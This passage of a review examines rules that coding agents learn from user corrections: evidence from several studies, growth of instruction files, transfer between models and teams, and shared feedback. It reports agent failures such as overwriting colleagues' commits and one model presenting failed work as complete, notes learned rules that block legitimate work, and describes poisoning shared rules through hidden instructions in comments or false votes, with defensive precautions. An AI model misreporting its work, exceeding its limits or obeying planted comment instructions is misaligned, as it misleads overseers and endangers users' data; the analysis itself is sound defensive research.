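Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rules generalise beyond individual tasks. The small number of rules partly supports this, since nine rules can't each describe just one of the coding agent's 54 accidents. But all three rounds used the same tasks, so when the rules stopped an accident in round 2, the agent had usually caused the same accident in round 1 and had a chance to write a rule about it.

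The tasks within a round also resembled one another. The coding benchmark contains 30 tasks in each of 25 risk categories, so a random sample of 100 would include about four tasks per category. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that tasks in the same category are so similar that one rule is often enough for all of them. The household tasks varied more, which makes the result on those tasks somewhat more impressive, but the agent had also seen them before.

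The experiment shows that an agent can stop repeating known accidents, which ThumbGate also offers in its force-push example. Writing the rules from half of the sample and testing them unchanged on the other half would have given much better evidence of generalisation.

### Two records of daily use

Several weeks of real corrections would be more convincing evidence than simulations, but the two available records have serious limitations. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty, 2026) describes four weeks of using such rules in a Microsoft team that maintains a platform of more than 35 services. The team's agents loaded a shared file of rules at the start of every session and worked through a checklist before submitting code. When the team accepted a review comment about a mistake that could plausibly recur, an engineer turned the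 comment into a rule.

For example, a reviewer noticed that an agent had closed a network client whose lifetime the software framework managed. The new rule forbids closing clients of that type. Over the four weeks, the number of behavioural rules grew from five to 18. Only seven of the 18 came from human reviewers, and the others came from automated reviews, production errors and the team's own analysis.

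The researchers tracked nine types of mistake after adding a rule against each one, and reported no recurrences in 74 "exposures". They counted every session after a rule was added as an exposure for that rule, whether or not the mistake could have occurred in it. There were 11 sessions in total, so a rule added in the second session has nine exposures, and the exposures for all nine rules add up to 74.

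Only four of the 11 sessions were mainly for generating and submitting code. The others included code review and incident investigation, which give an agent little opportunity to write a faulty log message or close a network client. Even if there had been 74 real opportunities and no recurrences, the true recurrence rate could still be as high as about 4%. With 20 real opportunities, it could be as high as 14%.

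Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty acknowledge that they had no control group doing the same tasks without the rules, so the mistakes might have been rare anyway. The team also kept adding rules during the observation period. Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty report that only 14% of review comments concerned mechanical errors or style, and interpret this as a shift towards questions of design, but they give no comparable figure from before the rules. They propose a benchmark that would supply the missing opportunities for error, using tasks where an agent would naturally be likely to repeat a prohibited mistake.

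Hassanzadeh Aliabadi found that 39 of the 118 failures recorded in his own repository over six weeks happened again after he had fixed them. Only eight clearly didn't recur for at least seven days, and the outcome of the other 71 is unknown, mostly because less than a week had passed. Of the six destructive or risky actions, one recurred, one didn't, and the outcome of the other four is unknown.

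These figures don't give a failure rate for learned rules, because almost half of the fixes added no rule or check. The fixes that did add checks are more informative. Each new check against outdated documentation stopped exact repeats of the pattern it described but missed another form of the same problem, which appeared within one to nine days. After he added a check on files that must change together, he found outdated counts of scripts. After he added a check on those counts, he found references to scripts under names no longer in use.

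A much larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), examined 20,574 real sessions. Conflicts between what developers wanted and what agents did persisted across neighbouring sessions in the same repository. The overall rate of conflict fell over time, but violations of developers' constraints made up a growing share, which doesn't necessarily mean there were more violations. Agents evidently continue to break constraints from one session to the next. The study did not follow individual corrections, so it can't show whether a learned rule would have prevented the violations.

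### How rule collections grow

A system that turns every correction into a rule will soon have many rules. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of instruction files in 1,867 public repositories. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. The files contain all kinds of instructions, not only learned rules.

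People rarely removed instructions one at a time. About two thirds of the removed instructions disappeared when someone deleted at least three quarters of a file's instructions at once. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through such a rewrite, the number of instructions grew by 2.8% per change to the file before the rewrite and by 4.8% after it.

The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti argues that people forget why they added an instruction and then don't dare to remove it. Let *h*(*a*) be the chance that someone deletes an instruction after *a* changes to the file, if it has survived until then. The chance that it survives forever is:

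(1 − *h*(0)) × (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × …

If *h* stayed constant, this product would shrink to zero and the file would eventually stop growing. But in Chakrabarti's data, *h* falls by half about every three changes, so the product stays well above zero. He estimates that 74.5% of instructions would never be deleted individually. If a team adds four instructions with each change, about three will stay until someone rewrites the whole file. *h* could also fall because useful instructions survive longer than useless ones, but a model based on that explanation fitted the data worse.

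Testing every combination of rules to find the unnecessary ones is impractical, because the median file has 39 instructions, which can be combined in about 550 billion ways. Random omission, as in the experiment by Pham and colleagues, needs far fewer tests but measures only average effects.

Chakrabarti suggests recording the reason for each instruction in a comment that only the file's maintainer sees. He tested this by having models reconstruct hidden requirements from reports of failed tasks. After 51 rounds, models without comments had written about three times as many instructions as necessary, while models with comments had written almost exactly the right number. Each set of instructions satisfied 44% of the requirements.

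That 44% is a discouraging result for learning from feedback. The original instructions satisfied 85.6% of the requirements, compared with 22.2% when there were no instructions. Chakrabarti suspects that the models fell short because the failure reports didn't identify which instruction was responsible. A bare thumbs-down doesn't identify the responsible instruction either.

He also tried pruning real instruction files from 11 repositories. With the original files, which had 111 instructions on average, the agent satisfied 42.1% of the relevant instructions. With versions that the repositories' own maintainers had cut to 27 instructions, it satisfied 37.5%. When a model pruned the files after reading reconstructed reasons for the instructions, it left 92, and the agent satisfied 44.2%. The sample is small, but the results suggest that drastic pruning can remove instructions the agent still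 needs.

Other experiments disagree about how much harm a long list does:

- *Instruction Capacity* (2026) found that models followed the first rules in a list almost perfectly, but followed later ones less and less reliably. A system that adds each new correction at the end would put it in the worst place.
- *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check. The share of essays that satisfied every rule fell as the number of rules grew. Some decline is unavoidable with this measure. If a model followed each rule 99% of the time, independently, it would satisfy all 10 rules in 90% of essays but all 160 in only 20%.
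- An experiment with 1,650 sessions, which Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites, found no significant effect of an instruction file's length, its order or conflicting instructions on how well agents followed it.

The results may differ because every rule in the essay experiment applied to every essay, while most rules in a coding project are irrelevant to most steps. Selecting only the relevant rules should reduce the problem, but Zhou and colleagues' system missed more relevant rules as its collection grew, and the share of selected rules that were relevant fell from 84.8% with 47 rules to 70.2% with 497.

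Rules can also contradict each other as a collection grows. In Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty's deployment, one rule required the agent to close every resource of a certain kind, and a later rule forbade it to close some network clients of that kind. A reviewer noticed the conflict, and the team added an exception to the older rule.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's collection of rules and task instructions grew from about 4,900 words to more than 17,000 in 18 days. He cut it by a third, but three weeks later it had grown by another 27%. A limit on the length of the main rules file had only moved the growth into other files.

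Some of these rules may no longer have been needed. When he replayed five old failures with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent finished four of the tasks. In three of them, it didn't repeat the old mistake even without the fix. In the fourth, it left outdated counts in the documentation every time without the check, and never with it.

He recommends replaying each rule's original task after a model upgrade, with the rule switched off, and retiring rules that make no difference. His 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55 in total. But he ran only three attempts per version, and an agent that makes a mistake in one attempt out of five would avoid it in all three about half the time. In the replay of a destructive Git command, the agent never tried the command, so the test couldn't show whether the check against it was still needed. Chakrabarti advises against automatically deleting instructions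 that affect safety, which would include the rule that protects colleagues' commits.

### When preferences change

A rule can also become wrong when the user changes their mind. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) treats this as a separate problem from incomplete knowledge, because a stored preference may have been correct when the agent learned it. For example, a team that once rejected every force-push to main may later agree on a routine for rewriting the branch's history.

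How a system stores preferences affects whether it detects such changes. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of assistants that serve the same user over many tasks, includes an example of a user whose tastes in food change. A memory that kept a single updated summary crossed out her old liking for spicy food and pork and added that she now excludes pork. Another memory stored separate records and retrieved those that seemed relevant, but it often missed ones it needed. The summary gave better results over her 20 tasks, though this is only one user.

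Rules that prohibit actions are probably harder to keep up to date than food preferences, because a wrong meal is easier to notice than a blocked action.

Zhou and colleagues tested changes to existing rules mainly on isolated corrections, and say they did not study users whose preferences change repeatedly over a long period. Their frozen test can't measure this either, because both the preferences and the rules stay the same. A longer experiment could test whether the system drops old rules as reliably as it learns new ones. It would alternate between learning and frozen tests, and users would withdraw or change some preferences in between.

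## Whether rules carry over to other models, agents and teams

A learned rule transfers if it works unchanged in a new setting. The new setting may differ in the model inside the agent, the agent itself, the project, or the person giving instructions. Success after one of these changes is only weak evidence that the rule will work after the others.

### One set of rules for several models

Two of the main experiments used several models but didn't move rules between them. Zhou and colleagues' system learned a separate set of rules for each model, and LiSA builds each guardrail's memory from that guardrail's own errors. LiSA does show that one model can use rules written by another, because Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the rules that a smaller model reads, but those rules still come from the smaller model's own mistakes.

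A smaller test by Zhou and colleagues comes closer to measuring whether rules transfer between models. They gave six models the same library of rules, built from one person's past corrections, and average compliance more than doubled. One of the six may have made some of the mistakes that led to those corrections.

Those rules expressed a user's preferences, which should be the easiest kind to transfer. A developer who wants debug files removed will want them removed whichever model created them. Other rules guard against mistakes that a particular model tends to make and that a different model may never make.

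The force-push rule has elements of both. The user will object to losing colleagues' commits whichever model is used, but the habit of adding `--force` after a rejected push may be specific to one model. Another model might instead delete the shared release branch from the server and upload its own copy, which a rule that forbids only `--force` would not cover. A rule against removing colleagues' commits would cover both cases.

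### How much models' mistakes overlap

*AgentGuard*'s failure records show how much mistakes differ between models. They come from *ABTest* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026), which tested three coding agents on Click, the Python library that *AgentGuard* later used.

Dai and colleagues started with 400 problem reports that users of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI posted on GitHub. In one report, a user asked Gemini CLI to move some files, and the agent wrongly said it had lost them. The researchers extracted recurring patterns of work and risky operations from the reports, and a model combined these into 647 test tasks. The tasks come from real complaints, but no user voted on the failures that the tests produced.

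Each of five combinations of agent and model attempted every task once. Automatic checks flagged 1,573 suspicious runs, and two researchers confirmed 642 of them as failures:

| Agent and model | Confirmed failures | Critical | Expected result missing | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 119 | 23 | 15 | 81 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 87 | 22 | 33 | 32 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 166 | 18 | 41 | 107 |
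| Codex CLI, GPT-4o-mini | 95 | 8 | 41 | 46 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 175 | 63 | 10 | 102 |

The lower totals for the two older models don't show that they were safer. The researchers excluded runs that ended too early to judge, and the automatic checks may have missed different numbers of failures for each model.

The two Claude models ran in the same agent on the same tasks but shared only nine failures, meaning cases where both models failed the same task in the same category. The two Codex models shared 28. If each model had failed at random, the Claude models would have shared about six failures and the Codex models about ten. So the models in each pair have some weaknesses in common, but most of the recorded failures occurred with only one of the two.

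The true overlap is probably larger. Each model attempted each task only once and might have failed different tasks on a second attempt. The checks also seem to have missed many failures. They led to at most 119 recorded failures by Claude Haiku 4.5 on the 382 tasks where any model failed (31%). When *AgentGuard*'s reviewers read every record from 100 of these tasks, they found abnormal actions in 69% of the runs without guardrails. The reviewers may have used stricter criteria, but the difference is still large.

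Two models can also break the same rule on different tasks, so the kinds of mistake matter more than the number of shared tasks. Dai and colleagues found these tendencies:

| Model | Typical behaviour in failures that the other model in the same agent did not share |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Continues after the work has gone off course, and creates extra files |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Presents partial or failed work as if it were complete |
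| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Pushes to finish under pressure and does too much |
| GPT-4o-mini | Stops before achieving the required result, and substitutes other steps |

In both agents, the newer model tended to do too much and the older one too little. A rule learned from Claude Haiku 3.5, such as "don't report success unless the output file exists", may be correct for Claude Haiku 4.5 without addressing its most common faults. Some rules could make the newer model worse. "Keep trying until the task is complete" might help a model that stops early, but it would encourage a model that already does too much to do more.

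The failures that the two Claude models shared often involved file paths, settings and output that other programs had to read. Dai and colleagues attribute these failures to the surrounding software, which both models used. Rules against such failures may still apply to a different model but become unnecessary if the developer fixes that software.

Upgrading an agent's model is probably the most common test of transfer in practice, because teams usually keep their old rules afterwards. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed old failures with a newer model and found that some rules had become unnecessary. An unnecessary prohibition still takes up space in the context window and can block legitimate work.

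### Rules learned from other agents' failures

*AgentGuard* tested its guardrails only on Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5. Its method learned from 461 of the 642 failure records, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 461 came from each agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 119 of the 642 records, so at least 342 of the 461 came from other combinations of agent and model. Claude Code produced 206 across all models, so at least 255 of the 461, or 55%, came from Codex CLI or Gemini CLI.

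This makes *AgentGuard* better evidence for transfer between agents than its description suggests. Guardrails learned mostly from other agents and models cut the share of Claude Code runs with abnormal actions by more than half. Because the researchers held out the test tasks, a Codex failure on one of them couldn't have influenced the rules.

But the learning set probably also included failures by the tested agent and model, about 85 of them if the researchers divided the records roughly in proportion. The experiment can't show whether the guardrails would have worked as well without those failures. A direct test would compare two sets of rules on new Claude Code tasks, one learned from Codex and Gemini failures alone and the other from the same number of Claude Code failures.

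The guardrails may also have transferred because they are general. One is to diagnose a failed command before making a single limited correction and retrying. Another is to preview which files a change will affect and stop if the effect is unexpectedly broad. Both make sense for almost any coding agent. A rule derived from one user's thumbs-down is likely to be narrower, and these results can't show whether it would transfer equally well.

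All the records and tests also used the same repository, so the experiment provides no evidence about other projects.

### Moving a guardrail's memory to a different kind of agent

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AGrail*, tested a more ambitious kind of transfer. AGrail is the checklist system that Kim and colleagues compared with LiSA. It keeps a memory of safety checks for each type of action and revises them as it works:

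1. A model rewrites the agent's proposed action in general terms, for example by removing specific names, and the system looks for similar actions in its memory.
2. A second model, the Analyzer, improves the stored checks for that type of action. If none fit, it writes new ones.
3. Another copy of the same model, the Executor, removes checks that seem wrong, redundant or too strict. It then applies the others, using a tool where necessary.
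4. If any check finds the action unsafe, AGrail blocks it. The system saves the remaining checks for later.

In Luo and colleagues' example, an agent is about to move a file to a folder that already contains a file with the same name. A useful check is to look for a file with that name at the destination before moving anything. This check resembles the one for lost commits, because both test whether an action will overwrite something.

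AGrail bases these decisions on written safety criteria and the models' judgments, without user votes, so a mistaken check can persist if both models accept it.

In the transfer experiment, AGrail first built its memory while guarding SeeAct, an agent that uses websites. One safety rule was that users without a driving licence could not rent a car. The researchers then gave AGrail the same memory to guard EHRAgent, which retrieves hospital patients' records. Its new task was to stop users from seeing data their role didn't permit. AGrail kept revising its memory during this second task, which used 100 random cases.

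| Model used by AGrail | Accuracy, new memory | Accuracy, transferred memory | Forbidden requests caught, new memory | Forbidden requests caught, transferred memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 94.0% | 100% | 89.3% |

Judging by the GPT-4o results, about 56 of the 100 requests were forbidden. AGrail caught them all when it started without the old memory, but missed six when it started with that memory. It didn't wrongly block any permitted requests in either case.

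The experiment could not show a benefit from the old memory, because accuracy without it was already 100% with both models. It could only show whether the old memory did harm, which it did with GPT-4o but not with Claude. Luo and colleagues nonetheless interpret the results as strong transferability.

The results also don't show how much of the old memory AGrail used. Clicking a button on a website has little in common with querying a hospital database. If no stored action matched the new one, the Analyzer would write new checks. Because AGrail kept learning during the test, even a relevant check might have changed before it was useful. The same model used the memory before and after the move, so the experiment didn't test transfer between models either.

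Another of their experiments meets the strict definition better, although it involves a smaller change. Luo and colleagues let AGrail learn from some subject areas of websites, then froze its memory and tested it on others. The agent and AGrail's model stayed the same. These are the average accuracies over three random splits:

| AGrail's memory | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | With GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
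| None | 89.7% | 65.9% |
| Frozen after learning | 93.9% | 68.0% |
| Still learning during the test | 94.6% | 77.8% |

With Claude, the frozen memory improved accuracy by about four points. AGrail already caught every forbidden action without it, so the whole improvement came from fewer mistaken blocks, which fell from 18.5% to 11.8% of all blocks. This is encouraging because learned rules most often do harm by blocking legitimate work.

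With GPT-4o-mini, the frozen memory improved accuracy by only two points, about the same as the variation between splits. Continued learning helped this model much more, but that improvement came partly from checks written for the new websites, so it isn't evidence of transfer.

The weaker model was also more sensitive to the order in which AGrail processed the cases. In a separate test with three different orders, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.3 points, compared with 1.2 for Claude. If a team shares a memory written by a weaker model, an unlucky order of cases may therefore worsen everyone's results.

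General rules are easier to apply to a new agent, but they were slightly less accurate than task-specific rules on the original website task. AGrail's accuracy was 97.5% with Claude and 95.0% with GPT-4o when it used broad criteria, which concern the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, compared with 99.1% and 97.5% when it used criteria written for that task.

*GuardAgent* (2024) describes an earlier system that also guards both website and healthcare agents. People describe the safety requirements in advance, and a guard agent plans how to check them, writes a program for the check and runs it. With four models, it was over 98% accurate on the healthcare cases and over 83% accurate on the website cases. This shows that one method can protect different agents. However, the system doesn't learn its requirements from users' thumbs-downs, and the healthcare requirements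 would make no sense for a website agent.

### Why the format is easier to move than the rule

Most prevention rules are short texts or small programs, which are easy to copy. The details that make them work are harder to transfer. A copied rule can fail in several ways:

| What differs | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names | A rule watches a tool called "shell", but the new agent's equivalent tool has another name | The check never runs |
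| When checks run | One agent can check a call beforehand, while another's plug-in checks only at the end of a turn | The system reports the accident too late |
| Project conventions | The shared branch is called "develop" instead of "main" | The rule protects the wrong branch |
| A model's habits | The new model overwrites work with a different command | The rule misses the new mistake |
| Permissions | A release manager may rewrite the branch, but other developers may not | The rule blocks authorised work, or allows work that should be blocked |

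The plug-ins that Zhou and colleagues released run checks at different times in different coding agents. Moving a rule from one agent to another could therefore change when its check runs, even if the rule's text stays the same.

Separating the general rule from the local facts would solve some of these problems. Luo and colleagues include a healthcare check in which a short function compares the database columns an action needs with those the user's role may read. The comparison works for any role or database, but somebody has to supply the correct lists of columns.

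The force-push rule could work the same way. The shared part would state that an agent may not remove other people's commits from a shared branch without permission. Each project would list its shared branches and the people who can authorise a rewrite. A developer would connect the rule to each agent's tool for running shell commands.

Under the strict definition, only the shared part would have transferred. This is a reasonable compromise, provided the team tests the new version before relying on it, because a mistake in the local facts can disable a good rule. For example, if a team forgets to list its release branch as shared, the check will let an agent overwrite that branch.

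Teams can test a copied rule with a few cases from the new setting: an action it should stop, a differently worded version of the same action, and a similar action it should allow. This takes far less work than collecting new thumbs-downs and would at least reveal a check that never runs.

### Differences between people

Even with the same model, agent and project, a rule learned from one person's thumbs-down may be wrong for a colleague. In the healthcare cases, which records a user may open depends on their role. If a system learns "never open diagnostic data" from one user's complaint, it may block a colleague who needs the data to treat a patient.

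Preferences also vary. Developers on one team probably agree more often than the strangers in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' chat study, especially about losing commits. They may agree much less about how long commit messages should be or how often an agent should ask for confirmation.

Two teams' rules can also cover the same topic but conflict. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) developed a taxonomy of desirable agent behaviour from 91 sets of rules that developers had written for coding agents. A common taxonomy suggests that developers care about many of the same subjects, but one team might tell its agent to add tests for every change while another tells its agent not to touch the tests at all.

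Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty's team at Microsoft turned a review comment into a shared rule only after accepting it. This step filters out purely personal preferences, while making a rule automatically from a single thumbs-down would not. However, their small study can't show how much one engineer's rule helped the others.

Sharing helps with rare accidents. If each developer's agent overwrites commits twice a year, a team of 20 would collect five complaints in less than seven weeks, while one developer would need two and a half years. Complaints from different people are also better evidence than repeated complaints from one person, as long as they concern separate accidents.

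But a threshold that works for one person may be far too low for a large group. Suppose that 5% of users dislike a certain harmless action, each user complains at most once, and they decide independently. The table shows the chance that enough of them complain to create a rule against it:

| Users sharing the rules | Rule after one complaint | Rule after five complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% |
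| 5 | 23% | Almost 0% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 99% | 56% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 97% |

If five complaints are enough to block an action, a system with 100 users would probably block one that 95 of them don't object to. A shared system therefore needs to measure how many users accept an action as well as how many complain. It can't count silence as acceptance, because users may not have noticed the action, so it would have to ask a sample of them.

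A single credible report may be enough to justify a shared rule against losing commits, because hardly anyone wants to lose them. Style preferences can remain personal unless the team adopts them.

### Mistaken and hostile votes

In a personal system, a mistaken vote disrupts the work of the person who made it, who can usually correct it. If the system is shared, the resulting rule also affects people who don't know why it exists. A colleague whose push is blocked may assume that the team agreed to the rule and stop trying without complaining.

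The risk is greater when someone deliberately submits false feedback. Fifteen false reports are enough to get a rule through LiSA's gate, even if five honest users have reported the opposite. The formula counts reports, not people, so one person could submit all fifteen unless the surrounding system prevents it.

A false report that a harmless action was dangerous can lead to a rule that interrupts everyone's work, while falsely reporting a correct block as a mistake can remove a protection. Wrongly removing a protection is more dangerous for actions such as force-pushing to main, because people may not notice a problem until commits are lost. Kim and colleagues' option of requiring more evidence for rules that allow actions would therefore be especially useful in a shared system.

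Written comments create another risk because a system that turns them into text rules may place a stranger's words, or a summary of them, in the context window of every colleague's agent. An attacker could hide an instruction in a comment, such as one telling agents to send log files to an outside address "for debugging". Counting votes would not filter out this instruction if a single comment could become a rule, or if the attacker controlled several accounts.

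Several precautions would limit the damage, though the experiments described here did not test them against hostile users:

- Count each person once per rule, and count only people with a real account and access to the project.
- Apply a new rule only to the person or project that it came from until someone responsible approves a wider scope.
- Require human approval for any rule that permits a previously blocked action, and do not let votes remove protections against the most serious accidents.
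- Treat users' comments as evidence about what happened, not as instructions for the model that writes the rule.
- Record which reports support each rule, so that an administrator can find and remove every rule that depends on a hostile account.

Some existing designs would make the last precaution fairly easy. *AgentGuard* links each rule to its evidence, and LiSA rebuilds its memory from all its reports every day. If an administrator deleted an attacker's reports, LiSA's next daily update would recalculate the counts without them. But the administrator would first have to recognise the attack, and any damage done in the meantime would remain.

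These precautions also delay good rules. If a colleague's agent has just erased a day's work by force-pushing to main, waiting a week for approval leaves everyone else exposed to the same accident. The team could immediately share a temporary rule that makes agents ask before force-pushing to main, then decide whether to keep, narrow or remove it after someone has examined the accident.
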